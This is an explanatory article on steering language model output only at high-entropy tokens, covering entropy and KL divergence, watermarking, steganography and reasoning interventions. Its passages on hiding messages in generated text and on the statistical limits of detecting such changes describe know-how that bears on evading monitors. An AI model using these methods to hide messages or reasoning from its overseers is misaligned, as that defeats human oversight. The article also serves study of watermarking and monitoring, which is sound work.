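# Steering language model outputs only at high-entropy tokens: watermarks, hidden messages and monitoring

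## What is a high-entropy decision point?

A large language model writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure draws one at random according to those probabilities. At most steps a single token holds nearly all the probability. At a minority of steps several tokens are plausible, so the result of the draw is hard to predict. Researchers call these steps high-entropy, after information theory's standard measure of uncertainty. Some techniques intervene only at these steps and leave the rest of the text alone. Some of them mark a text so that people can later check which model wrote it, others hide messages in it, and others try to improve a model's reasoning. People who monitor models for misbehaviour also care about these steps, because hiding content in a text requires a choice between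 plausible tokens.

Around 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of an English text and used their success to estimate how unpredictable English is. Developers now train language models on essentially the same task, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English*.

### How a model writes

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many of the measurements below come from Alibaba's Qwen models, which choose each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000.

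Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe the writing of a token as two steps. In the first, the model computes a score zᵢ (a "logit") for every token i in the vocabulary. The software divides the scores by a number T, the temperature, and converts them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The result is the next-token distribution. A larger T flattens it, and as T approaches zero, all the probability shifts to the top-scoring token. Many systems then discard unlikely tokens. One common filter, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

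In the second step, the software draws a token using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. The inverse-transform sampler draws one number u between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order, and stops at the first token that brings the running total above u. If two tokens have probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, a u of 0.5 gives the first token and a u of 0.98 gives the second. The Gumbel-max sampler draws a separate noise value for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the largest sum. Any given token is equally likely to be drawn under either method.

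Once the distribution and the seed are fixed, either sampler always returns the same token, so all the intended randomness in a text comes from the seed. Rinberg and colleagues note that in practice, small hardware and software effects slightly change the computed probabilities, so repeated runs with the same seed often diverge.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a next-token distribution p is

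H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Take the choice between two tokens at 0.97 and 0.03. The first contributes 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 0.043 bits and the second 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.152 bits, about 0.19 bits in all. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits.

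| Next-token distribution | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Four equal options | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 150,000 equal options | 17.2 | 11.9 |

Entropy describes one distribution. To describe how far an intervention has moved a distribution, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If p is the model's original distribution and q the changed one, then

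D(q‖p) = Σᵥ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Shifting the 0.97/0.03 choice to 0.90/0.10 gives a divergence of about 0.076 bits. Swapping the distributions gives 0.053 bits, because the divergence depends on their order.

### How entropy is spread in real text

The most cited measurement comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, work through problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at temperature 1. They computed the entropy at more than a million tokens of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of tokens and above 0.672 at 20%. The 0.672 figure is the 80th percentile of this sample and doesn't mark a natural boundary.

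Wang and colleagues write "log" in their formula without giving a base, so their entropy figures could be in nats or bits. Nats are more likely, because the standard numerical libraries compute natural logarithms by default. The unit hardly matters for the lower figure, since an entropy below 0.01 in either unit means that the top token has at least 99% of the probability. It does matter for anyone reusing the upper figure as a threshold, because 0.672 nats corresponds to a 60/40 choice between two tokens, while 0.672 bits corresponds to a choice of about 82/18.

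Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times and compared the 100 highest with the 100 lowest. The high-entropy group consists mostly of words that connect steps of reasoning ("wait", "however", "thus", "because") or introduce an assumption ("suppose", "given"). The low-entropy group contains word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Entropy is measured at each position in a text, so the same word can have high entropy in one place and low entropy in another. In *EARL* (2025), a study of models that write hardware-design code, the keyword "begin" has low entropy where the syntax requires it and high entropy where the structure of the circuit is not yet decided.

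The skewed pattern also appears in other studies. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 45.9 million reasoning tokens from three DeepSeek models on seven datasets. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, and the most frequent words in the fifth with the highest entropy were mainly transitions. Their word chart includes only complete English words, so it omits any digits, symbols or word fragments in that fifth. *HTPO* (2026) found the same two groups of words with Qwen3-8B on a different set of maths problems, and *Cliff Tokens* (2026) found a peak at zero entropy across seven models.

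The peak also appears with human-written text. Scheibner and colleagues fed web pages to a small open model and recorded its entropy at each token. With more of a page as context, the distribution developed a peak near zero.

A high-entropy position is usually a near-even choice between two or three tokens, out of a vocabulary of a hundred thousand or more. *HE-SNR* (2026) computed entropy over the ten likeliest tokens at each position in the answers to 5,000 maths questions, using four base models (models not trained as chat assistants). The values clustered at ln 1, ln 2 and ln 3, which are the entropies of an even choice among one, two and three tokens. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that in routine tasks with Llama and Mistral models, the top token has at least half the probability in more than 90% of cases.

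Some tokens are predictable because they complete stock phrases. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, searched 115 million reasoning tokens from the model QwQ-32B for frequent multi-token phrases, such as "let me reconsider", and measured the entropy inside them. Once a phrase had begun, the tokens that completed it had 33% less entropy than ordinary tokens if the phrase was two tokens long, and 79% less if it was sixteen or longer. Three-token phrases showed no reduction. The uncertainty is mostly at the start of a phrase, so a choice made there can determine several tokens.

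### What changes the picture

Entropy depends on the sampling settings, so an entropy figure means little without them. Temperature changes entropy directly, through the formula above. The earlier 0.97/0.03 choice has 0.19 bits at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the same scores give about 0.85/0.15, or 0.61 bits, and at temperature 0.5 they give 0.999/0.001, or 0.01 bits. Four equal options stay at 2 bits at any temperature. Filtering also changes entropy. In the 0.97/0.03 case, a top-p filter set at 0.9 removes the 3% token, which reduces the entropy to zero.

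Entropy also depends on the kind of text. *WaterMod* (2025) compared one small Qwen model on three tasks and found lower average entropy when it solved school maths problems or wrote Python than when it continued web prose. Syntax and arithmetic both leave few options. Entropy also varies within code. When models wrote the same graphics-processor routine in different programming notations, *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) measured mean entropies 1.5 to 1.8 times as high in TVM IR, a compiler's internal notation, as in Nvidia's widely used CUDA. The experiment does not isolate the cause, though the obvious explanation is familiarity from training data. *EARL* found that the uncertain positions in hardware code were the ones that set timing and control, where a different token gives a different circuit. In ordinary language, Scheibner and colleagues found poems markedly less predictable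 than web pages or Wikipedia. Even for one model in one setting, entropy varies with the request. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, contrast asking where Mount Whitney is with asking for a dreamy haiku about a Californian trail.

The largest influence on entropy may be the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) express entropy as a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. It can be read as the effective number of options at each step. Sampling at temperature 1 with a top-p filter of 0.9, they found that chat training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of a response, the reduction could be tenfold, from 12 options to 1.2.

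They also used a story-writing task to measure how much different stages of training lowered the branching factor. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, fine-tuning on example answers lowered it by 42.3%, and later training on human preferences lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. The decline therefore doesn't come from a single stage, and how much each stage contributes depends on the training recipe.

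These ratios depend on the settings. In a separate test on science and maths questions, Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and found almost no gap, with 1.31 options for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the chat version. The twofold-to-fivefold figure describes fairly free sampling and shouldn't be applied to a base model sampled at low temperature on a constrained task.

The branching factor tends to fall as a text goes on, in both base and chat models. Surprising input can raise it. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model's own earlier text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then began to fall again.

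Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the usual way to train reasoning models, seems to have a much smaller effect on which positions have high entropy. Wang and colleagues compared the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in a Qwen3-14B base model and in the same model after this training, and found that 86.67% of them were the same. Entropy changed mostly at positions where it was already high.

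Average entropy is harder to compare across studies than these contrasts within a single study. Zhao and colleagues report a mean of 1.27 bits for QwQ-32B's reasoning tokens outside stock phrases. Yang and colleagues report a branching factor of 1.23 for DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which corresponds to 0.3 bits. The two numbers come from different models, texts and sampling settings, and nobody has reconciled them, so the average is much less well established than the shape of the distribution.

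### Three things called uncertainty

Entropy over tokens differs from uncertainty about meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France is equally likely to begin its answer with "Paris", "The" or "It". The entropy at the first token is 1.58 bits, even though every continuation names the same city. Yang and colleagues credit Kuhn and colleagues (2023) with a measure of uncertainty about meaning called semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling many answers, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the entropy over the groups. In this example, the semantic entropy would be zero.

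Entropy is also different from doubt about a fact. It is computed only from the model's own probabilities, so it can be close to zero when the model repeats a common error it has absorbed. There is some link between entropy and error. *Cliff Tokens* found that the tokens at which mathematical solutions start to fail tend to have higher entropy than tokens in general, but in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-4B, most of these tokens were still the model's first choice. *ERR+* (2026) found that entropy falls more sharply over the course of correct solutions than incorrect ones, and calls such drops a reliable indicator of reasoning quality. This claim is too strong, because a difference between pooled averages doesn't show how often the drop would correctly classify a single solution. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compared a correct and an incorrect response from a Qwen maths model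 and found the same pattern in both, with high entropy at candidate turning points and low entropy in between. Two responses are thin evidence, but they fit the other findings, which suggest that low-entropy tokens can be wrong and high-entropy ones harmless.

Wang and colleagues call their high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because these often send the reasoning in different directions, but high entropy and forking do not always coincide. An even choice between "big" and "large" has an entropy of 1 bit and may change nothing that follows, while a 3% chance of the word "not" has an entropy of 0.19 bits and can reverse a conclusion. It is clearer to reserve "forking token" for a position where a different choice leads to a materially different continuation, whatever its entropy, and to measure how much these positions overlap with high-entropy ones.

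### Acting only where entropy is high

The proposal examined here uses entropy as a switch. At each step, the software computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and compares it with a threshold. Below the threshold, the model writes as usual. Above it, the choice of token is influenced by a secret key for a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies the author), a hidden message, or a different temperature, as in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments. A monitor could use the same switch to decide which tokens to examine.

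Steering only at high-entropy tokens leaves most of the text unchanged but still offers many places to act. QwQ-32B's solutions averaged about 10,000 tokens across the five maths benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used. If a fifth of those positions counted as uncertain, a solution of that length would offer about 2,000 places to act. The entropy threshold is hard to set, however. Guan and colleagues stopped counting tokens above a fixed entropy because no single cut-off worked across models and levels of difficulty. A threshold tuned on a reasoning model's mathematics at temperature 1 could leave very few positions in a chat assistant's Python at temperature 0.6.

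## Why does it cost little to change a token where the model is uncertain?

If a model gives two tokens an even chance, it would have written each half the time, so pushing it towards one changes the statistics of its text only a little. Pushing it towards a token with a 1% chance produces text it would rarely have written. KL divergence measures this difference.

### The cost of a shift

A simple way to steer a model is to pick a set of tokens to favour and add a constant d, the bias, to each of their logits. Since the software exponentiates logits to get probabilities, the bias multiplies the weight of each favoured token by e^d. Let q, here a single number, be the total probability of the favoured set before the change. Its weight becomes q e^d, the other tokens keep 1 − q, and dividing by the sum gives the new probability:

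q' = q e^d / (1 − q + q e^d)

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used this rule with a pseudorandom "green list" as the favoured set.

To find the KL cost, write Z for the denominator. The probability of each favoured token changes by a factor e^d / Z and that of every other token by 1/Z. The logarithms of these factors are d − log Z and −log Z. Averaging them over the changed distribution gives

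D = q'(d − log Z) + (1 − q')(−log Z) = d q' − log Z

or, with d eliminated,

D = q' log(q'/q) + (1 − q') log((1 − q')/(1 − q))

Raising q from 0.50 to 0.88 takes a bias of about 2 and gives a KL divergence from the original distribution of 0.88 ln(0.88/0.50) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.50) ≈ 0.33 nats. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.88 takes a bias of about 6.6 and gives 0.88 ln(0.88/0.01) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.99) ≈ 3.69 nats, eleven times as much. The second shift is larger, but starting from 0.01 gives a higher divergence even when the shifts are equal. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 gives 0.0002 nats, and going from 0.01 to 0.02 gives 0.0039, about twenty times as much.

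The KL divergence between the changed and original models limits how reliably anyone can detect the change. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if this divergence is D nats, the false-positive and false-negative rates of any test to distinguish their outputs add up to at least 1 − √(1 − e^(−D)). Guessing gives a sum of 1. At 0.33 nats the sum can't fall below about 0.47, so a single shift of this kind is hard to detect. At 3.69 nats the minimum is about 0.01.

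### Small biases

As the bias grows, q' rises at the rate q'(1 − q'). The cost rises at d times that rate, a special case of a result in Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*. While d is small, q'(1 − q') stays close to q(1 − q), and integrating from zero gives

shift ≈ d q(1 − q)

cost ≈ d² q(1 − q) / 2

For an even split and a bias of 0.5, the KL divergence is approximately 0.031 nats by the approximation and 0.030 by the exact formula. At a bias of 2, the approximation gives 0.50 nats instead of 0.33, so the table uses the safer exact formula to show the effect of that bias from different starting probabilities.

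| q before | q' after | Shift | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
| 0.10 | 0.451 | 0.351 | 0.408 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.328 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.085 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

The same bias does almost nothing when the set's starting probability, q, is close to 0 or 1. Its cost peaks when q is somewhat below 0.5. A formula in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak for a bias of 2 at q ≈ 0.21. The paper also shows that for a given q, the cost can never exceed −log q, however large the bias. This limit is 0.69 nats at q = 0.5 and 4.61 nats at q = 0.01.

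These formulas depend on how the favoured set divides the probability, not directly on entropy. A q near one half guarantees high entropy, but the converse is false. For example, when the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, a favoured set made up of a random half of the vocabulary will contain both or neither about half the time. The bias then has almost no effect, even though the entropy is a full bit.

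### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose someone wants to favour chosen tokens throughout a text while keeping the total KL divergence within a limit. Cai and colleagues show that the divergence for the whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, a property that most other measures of distance lack. The problem is then to divide the allowed divergence among positions so that the total shift toward the chosen tokens is as large as possible.

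The two rates above show that at a position with bias d, KL divergence rises d times as fast as the shift. If one position has a bias of 3 and another a bias of 1, giving up a small shift at the first frees enough KL divergence for three times as much shift at the second. Such trades increase the total shift without adding KL divergence until the bias is the same everywhere. Cai and colleagues prove this for the equivalent problem of reaching a required average shift with the least KL divergence. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that at a single position, adding one constant to the favoured logits produces a larger shift than any other change with the same KL divergence.

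Suppose a text has two positions, and the favoured tokens have a combined probability of 0.50 at the first and 0.01 at the second. Adding a bias of 2 to the favoured tokens' logits at both positions raises these probabilities by a total of 0.440, with a total KL divergence of 0.405 nats. The first position, where the model is uncertain, accounts for 87% of the increase and 81% of the KL divergence, even though the bias was applied without measuring entropy. Steering only at that position, with a larger bias that gives the same total KL divergence, produces an increase of only 0.416. KL divergence alone therefore gives no reason for a hard entropy threshold, though in this example a threshold makes the increase only slightly smaller.

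This only works for moderate biases. A bias of 4.6 raises a set of tokens with a total probability of 1% to 50%, and larger biases start to override tokens the model was nearly sure of. Cai and colleagues measured the effect by favouring a random half of the vocabulary while Llama-3-8B continued web text. The average distortion was 0.05 nats per token with a bias of 1 and 1.2 with a bias of 10. If the probability had been split evenly between favoured and other tokens at every position, the formula would give 0.11 and 0.69. The weak bias caused less distortion than this because most positions barely changed, and the strong bias caused more because it forced the model off near-certain tokens.

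The best bias is constant within a text but differs between texts. Cai and colleagues compare a question about the capital of the UK with one about a favourite colour. The factual answer needs a larger bias to reach the same total shift. The right bias can't be computed in advance because it depends on tokens the model hasn't written yet, so their algorithm adjusts it during generation. The proof also assumes a fixed sequence of distributions, but in practice each changed token alters the distributions that follow.

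Limiting the change to the model's distribution in a different way leads to a different choice of biases. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that can fill in tokens out of order, caps the KL divergence at each token separately, so each position gets its own bias. A cap of 0.1 nats allows a bias of about 0.9 where q is 0.50 and about 2.2 where q is 0.01, so unlikely tokens get a larger bias.

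In *Optimizing Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Wouters (2023) measures damage to the text by log-perplexity, the average of −log p over the tokens written, where p is the original model's probability. This damage grows in direct proportion to the shift in probability, so a partial shift is never better than both a full shift and none. The best plan therefore applies a hard threshold to expected damage instead of entropy, forcing a favoured token wherever the damage is below the threshold and leaving the other positions alone. Cai and colleagues object that log-perplexity is a poor measure of distortion, since a model that always wrote its most likely token would improve its score while losing all variety.

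When the goal is to add entropy, it can be better to change the probabilities where the model is more certain. *Relatively-Secure LLM-Based Steganography via Constrained Markov Decision Processes for High-Efficiency Embedding* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies how to add entropy to a model's output, which makes room for more hidden bits, while limiting total variation, the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the paper's simplest model, with two tokens and a memory of one token, the best plan changes the more predictable state first. This is because a small step from 0.99/0.01 toward an even split adds a lot of entropy, while an even split already has the maximum.

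### What does justify a threshold

The best argument for an entropy threshold is that a single wrong token can ruin some texts. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a Python function should return a "sum". The random split of the vocabulary favoured "mean", so the model wrote that instead and the program broke. Keeping the KL divergence small does little to prevent this. Suppose a program has 40 near-certain positions, each with a 0.1% chance of one fatal token. Adding a bias of 2 to a random half of the vocabulary raises the chance of at least one fatal token from about 4% to about 9%. Yet the total KL divergence is only 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the divergence from shifting one 50/50 choice to 88/12.

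Lee and colleagues tested an entropy threshold for watermarking with the code model StarCoder. Without a watermark, StarCoder solved 33.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The researchers then chose the watermark settings that kept the most code working with a detection score of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With these settings, StarCoder solved 25.3% of the problems when every token was biased and 32.6% when only tokens above the threshold were. On the data-science problems of DS-1000, it solved 26.3% without a watermark, 8.6% with every token biased and 18.8% with the threshold. The threshold helped both by leaving low-entropy tokens unbiased and by excluding them from detection, which allowed a weaker bias on the rest.

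Counting only uncertain tokens can also make a watermark easier to detect. A detector that counts favoured tokens has to separate the excess from chance variation, and near-certain tokens add variation but hardly any excess. If 40 of 200 tokens are uncertain and land in the favoured half 88% of the time, while the other 160 do so 50% of the time, the expected excess is about 15 tokens. That is 2.1 standard deviations over all 200 tokens, but 4.8 over the 40 uncertain ones. Lee and colleagues prove a related result, provided the threshold doesn't discard too many tokens. A detector could instead keep every token and give the uncertain ones more weight, an approach that *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) mentions in its review of earlier work.

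Saving computation is a weaker argument for steering only at high-entropy tokens. The software needs the full next-token distribution to compute the entropy, and once it has that, adding a bias takes almost no time. A threshold can even add work at detection: the detector of Kirchenbauer and colleagues runs without the language model, whereas the thresholded procedure described in *Invisible Entropy* (2025) computes every token's entropy again. A threshold saves much computation only when the intervention itself needs a lot, for instance when it has to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

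### Keyed sampling

Biasing changes the distribution and then draws from it as usual. Keyed sampling keeps the model's distribution and replaces the sampler's random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and, usually, the preceding tokens. With the inverse-transform sampler and a 0.97/0.03 choice, 97% of keys give a number below 0.97, which selects the first token. Averaged over keys, the probabilities are exactly the model's own. Biasing a random half of the vocabulary changes the average probabilities. A bias of 2, for example, raises the average probability of the 3% token to about 6%.

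For any single key, however, keyed sampling changes the distribution drastically. The key and the context determine the token, so its probability goes from p to 1, which gives a KL divergence of −log p from the original distribution. Cai and colleagues show that this divergence, averaged over keys, equals the entropy of the original distribution. It is 0.69 nats for an even choice between two tokens, about twice the 0.33 nats from a bias of 2, and zero for a certain token. Keyed sampling therefore also changes the distribution only where the model is uncertain, without needing a threshold.

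Methods that preserve the average distribution reduce variety, because the same key and prompt always produce the same text. Gloaguen and colleagues measured this by drawing 100 answers to each of 100 questions from Llama-3.1-8B. At equal detectability, methods that constrained only the average distribution gave the best text quality but the most repetitive answers. Tsur and colleagues start from a scheme that preserves the average and optionally "tilt" it, accepting some distortion to make detection easier. It is harder to say whether an observer who sees many outputs could notice keyed sampling, because that depends on how the software generates and reuses its random numbers.

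### What KL leaves out

KL divergence is calculated from token probabilities alone, so it doesn't measure how much a change alters the meaning. If a model assessing a loan application gives "approve" and "reject" equal probability, raising "reject" to 88% produces a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, the same as an identical shift from "big" to "large". Once the model has written "reject", it will go on to justify the rejection, but those later tokens add nothing to the divergence if the software leaves them alone. A change of a third of a nat can therefore reverse a text's conclusion, and only experiments can show how often a choice at an uncertain token has an effect that large.

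## Does intervening only at uncertain tokens change what a model does?

Researchers have intervened at uncertain tokens by changing how randomly the model samples there, training it only on those tokens, adjusting its probabilities, or letting a stronger model choose the token. Most of these experiments use maths problems, because software can check the answers. Intervening at a small share of tokens can change many final answers. This work often assumes that the uncertain tokens are the ones that determine the answer, but the evidence for that is weaker.

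### Changing the temperature

In the simplest test, Wang and colleagues had a model solve AIME problems with one temperature at tokens where entropy exceeded 0.672 and another at all other tokens. They held one temperature at 1 and varied the other.

Lowering the temperature at uncertain tokens hurt scores much more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it at other tokens could turn the output into nonsense and gave far worse scores than raising it at uncertain tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertain tokens act as forks in the reasoning and benefit from a higher temperature than the rest.

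Most of this result has a simpler explanation. Lowering the temperature hardly affects a near-certain token, because the top option already has almost all the probability. Halving the temperature shifts a 0.97/0.03 choice by only 3 points, but a 0.60/0.40 choice by 9. Raising the temperature makes the unlikely option more common at near-certain positions, where it is often a wrong digit or a broken word. Since four-fifths of the text consists of lower-entropy tokens, these errors add up quickly. The same pattern could therefore appear even if no single uncertain token mattered much, so the experiment shows where a model tolerates randomness but not how much each choice matters.

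### Training on uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues also restricted training to uncertain tokens. They used DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of worse-than-average answers less likely. Every token in an answer normally gets the same credit or blame, but Wang and colleagues used only the updates from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six maths benchmarks, and the gain in percentage points.

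| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Gain | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 4.1 | 11.0 |

Discarding four-fifths of the updates did not harm the smallest model and helped the two larger ones. The largest gain was 11 points on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so the model solved about three more per attempt. When the researchers trained the 8B model only on the other 80% of tokens, its performance dropped substantially. The exact cut-off mattered less, since keeping 10% of tokens was only slightly worse than keeping 20% for the two larger models. Keeping all of them was clearly worse. The 32B model trained on the top 10% or 20% also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although its training data was mainly maths.

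Part of this result follows from how the updates work. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. The slope is 0.5 for a token at 50% and 0.01 for a token at 99%, so most low-entropy tokens contribute little to training, whatever their role in the reasoning. This explains why dropping them is nearly harmless, but not why it helped the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that it preserves exploration, since average entropy stayed higher when training used 20% of tokens than at the other proportions they tried. The models trained this way also wrote answers that were 1,400 to 2,900 tokens longer on average, which may account for some of the gain.

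The evidence outside the Qwen family is limited. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers written by Qwen3-32B. Training only on uncertain tokens then beat training on all tokens, but the researchers call this result less convincing because both versions scored very low on AIME 2024.

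### Guiding the model at uncertain tokens

An intervention can also leave the model as it is and adjust its probabilities while it writes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, do this with a method they call Minimal Test-Time Intervention. Where entropy is above a threshold, the software temporarily adds a short negative prompt, the words "OUTPUT ERROR", to the end of the text and runs the model again for that one token. This gives a second distribution, which shows what the model would write after a notice of an error. The method then pushes the original distribution away from the second one:

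new probability of v ∝ p(v)^1.5 / n(v)^0.5

Here p is the original distribution and n the one with the negative prompt. The technique, known as classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation.

Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.50 each, but gives them 0.80 and 0.20 under the negative prompt. Guidance then gives the first token 0.33 and the second 0.67. To reverse a preference the model already has, the negative prompt must favour the preferred token by more than the cube of the original odds. For a 0.60/0.40 choice, probabilities of about 0.77/0.23 under the negative prompt are enough. For a 0.97/0.03 choice, the odds under the negative prompt would have to reach almost 34,000 to 1, so guidance can hardly ever reverse a near-certain choice. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues guided every token of Qwen3-8B's Python solutions, most of the model's top choices stayed the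 same, and those that changed were mainly at high-entropy positions.

Their most direct test of the threshold used Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024.

| Where guidance acted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 73.75% |
| Every token | 73.34% |
| Only where entropy was 1.5 or less | 71.67% |
| Only where entropy was above 1.5 | 78.34% |

The last setting affected 1.9% of tokens. Each figure is an average over eight attempts at each of 30 problems, or 240 attempts. Compared with no guidance, guidance at uncertain tokens produced 11 more correct answers, and guidance at the other tokens produced 5 fewer. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be about 4 percentage points. Repeated attempts at the same problems vary less than that, but the drop to 71.67% could easily be chance, and the rise to 78.34% is only suggestive.

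Another result in the same study also suggests that the scores are noisy. With the model Ling-mini-2.0 and a threshold of 2.0, the score rose from 60% to 65%, although guidance affected only 0.01% of tokens. Random variation of several points is a more likely explanation than such a large effect from so few changes. The better evidence is that guidance beat the unguided model in 22 of 25 cases, across five models and five thresholds. However, these cases are not independent, because all five results for each model are compared with the same unguided score. If that score was low by chance, all five would look good.

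Some of the larger gains elsewhere in the study came from reducing repetition. The main comparison used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and can make a model repeat itself. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 29.29% without guidance, because its answers were highly repetitive, and 51.52% with guidance. This benchmark accounts for about a third of the model's average gain of 9.28 points. Ordinary random sampling can also stop this kind of repetition, so the gain is weak evidence of better reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, the best average gain was 1 point.

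The content of the negative prompt explains only part of the effect. Phrases about errors worked best, but meaningless ones such as "apple" also worked better than no guidance. Simply disturbing the model at uncertain points seems to help, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues don't settle why.

The entropy threshold does save computation here, because guidance requires a second run of the model. Qwen3-14B took 4,547 seconds on five benchmarks without guidance, 12,411 with guidance at every token, and 4,551 with an entropy threshold of 1.0.

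Entropy can also be used to decide when to make a larger intervention. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) measure entropy at the first token of each reasoning step to decide whether to generate several possible next steps. Each of these starts with a different cue, such as a phrase that introduces a summary, and the software keeps the one that scores best on measures of fluency and "reasoning depth". On maths and science tests, this cut the reasoning to 40–50% of its original length with similar or better accuracy.

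### Letting a stronger model choose

A more powerful intervention is to replace the token with one from a better model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a very small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, generates most of the text. Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, computes its own next-token distribution at every step. Where the two distributions differ sharply, Qwen3-8B supplies a single token and the smaller model then continues.

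Shen and colleagues measure disagreement by cross-entropy:

C = −Σᵥ b(v) log r(v)

where b is the small model's distribution and r is the stronger model's. The stronger model takes over when this score exceeds a threshold, set in advance on 500 school maths problems, and is also well above its average over the previous 64 tokens.

When the stronger model wrote about 8% of tokens, the pair matched a reasoning-trained version of the small model on pass@8, the share of problems that at least one of eight attempts solves. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks for different ways of choosing which tokens to replace.

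| Tokens from the stronger model | Share | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Start of the text | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| High cross-entropy | 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| High cross-entropy | 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| High KL divergence | 8% | 55.4% | 74.6% |
| High entropy in the small model | 8% | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| All | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

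The choice of position matters. Replacing 4% of tokens where the models disagreed helped more than replacing 25% at random or at the start. The intervention also did little damage. With 13% of tokens replaced, 152 of 400 problems went from unsolved to solved under pass@8, and 3 went from solved to unsolved.

The most relevant result here is the one for entropy. Shen and colleagues present entropy as a substitute for disagreement that takes less compute, because it requires the stronger model only at the tokens that model writes. But in their figures, entropy is also the best trigger. At the same 8% share of tokens, using entropy gave an accuracy about 10 points higher than using KL divergence.

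Disagreement nevertheless predicted failure better than entropy did. Shen and colleagues averaged the 100 highest scores in each solution and tested how well that average separated wrong solutions from correct ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the AUROC was 0.718 for entropy and 0.773 for disagreement. On the easier GSM8K problems, it was 0.817 for entropy and 0.851 for disagreement.

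These differences are small, considering that the disagreement score uses a model that gets 97.4% on MATH500, while the small model gets 27.6%. The two measures also overlap by definition, because cross-entropy is the small model's entropy plus the KL divergence between the models. Length may also matter, because a longer solution has more tokens from which to take the top 100. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, both figures will be higher.

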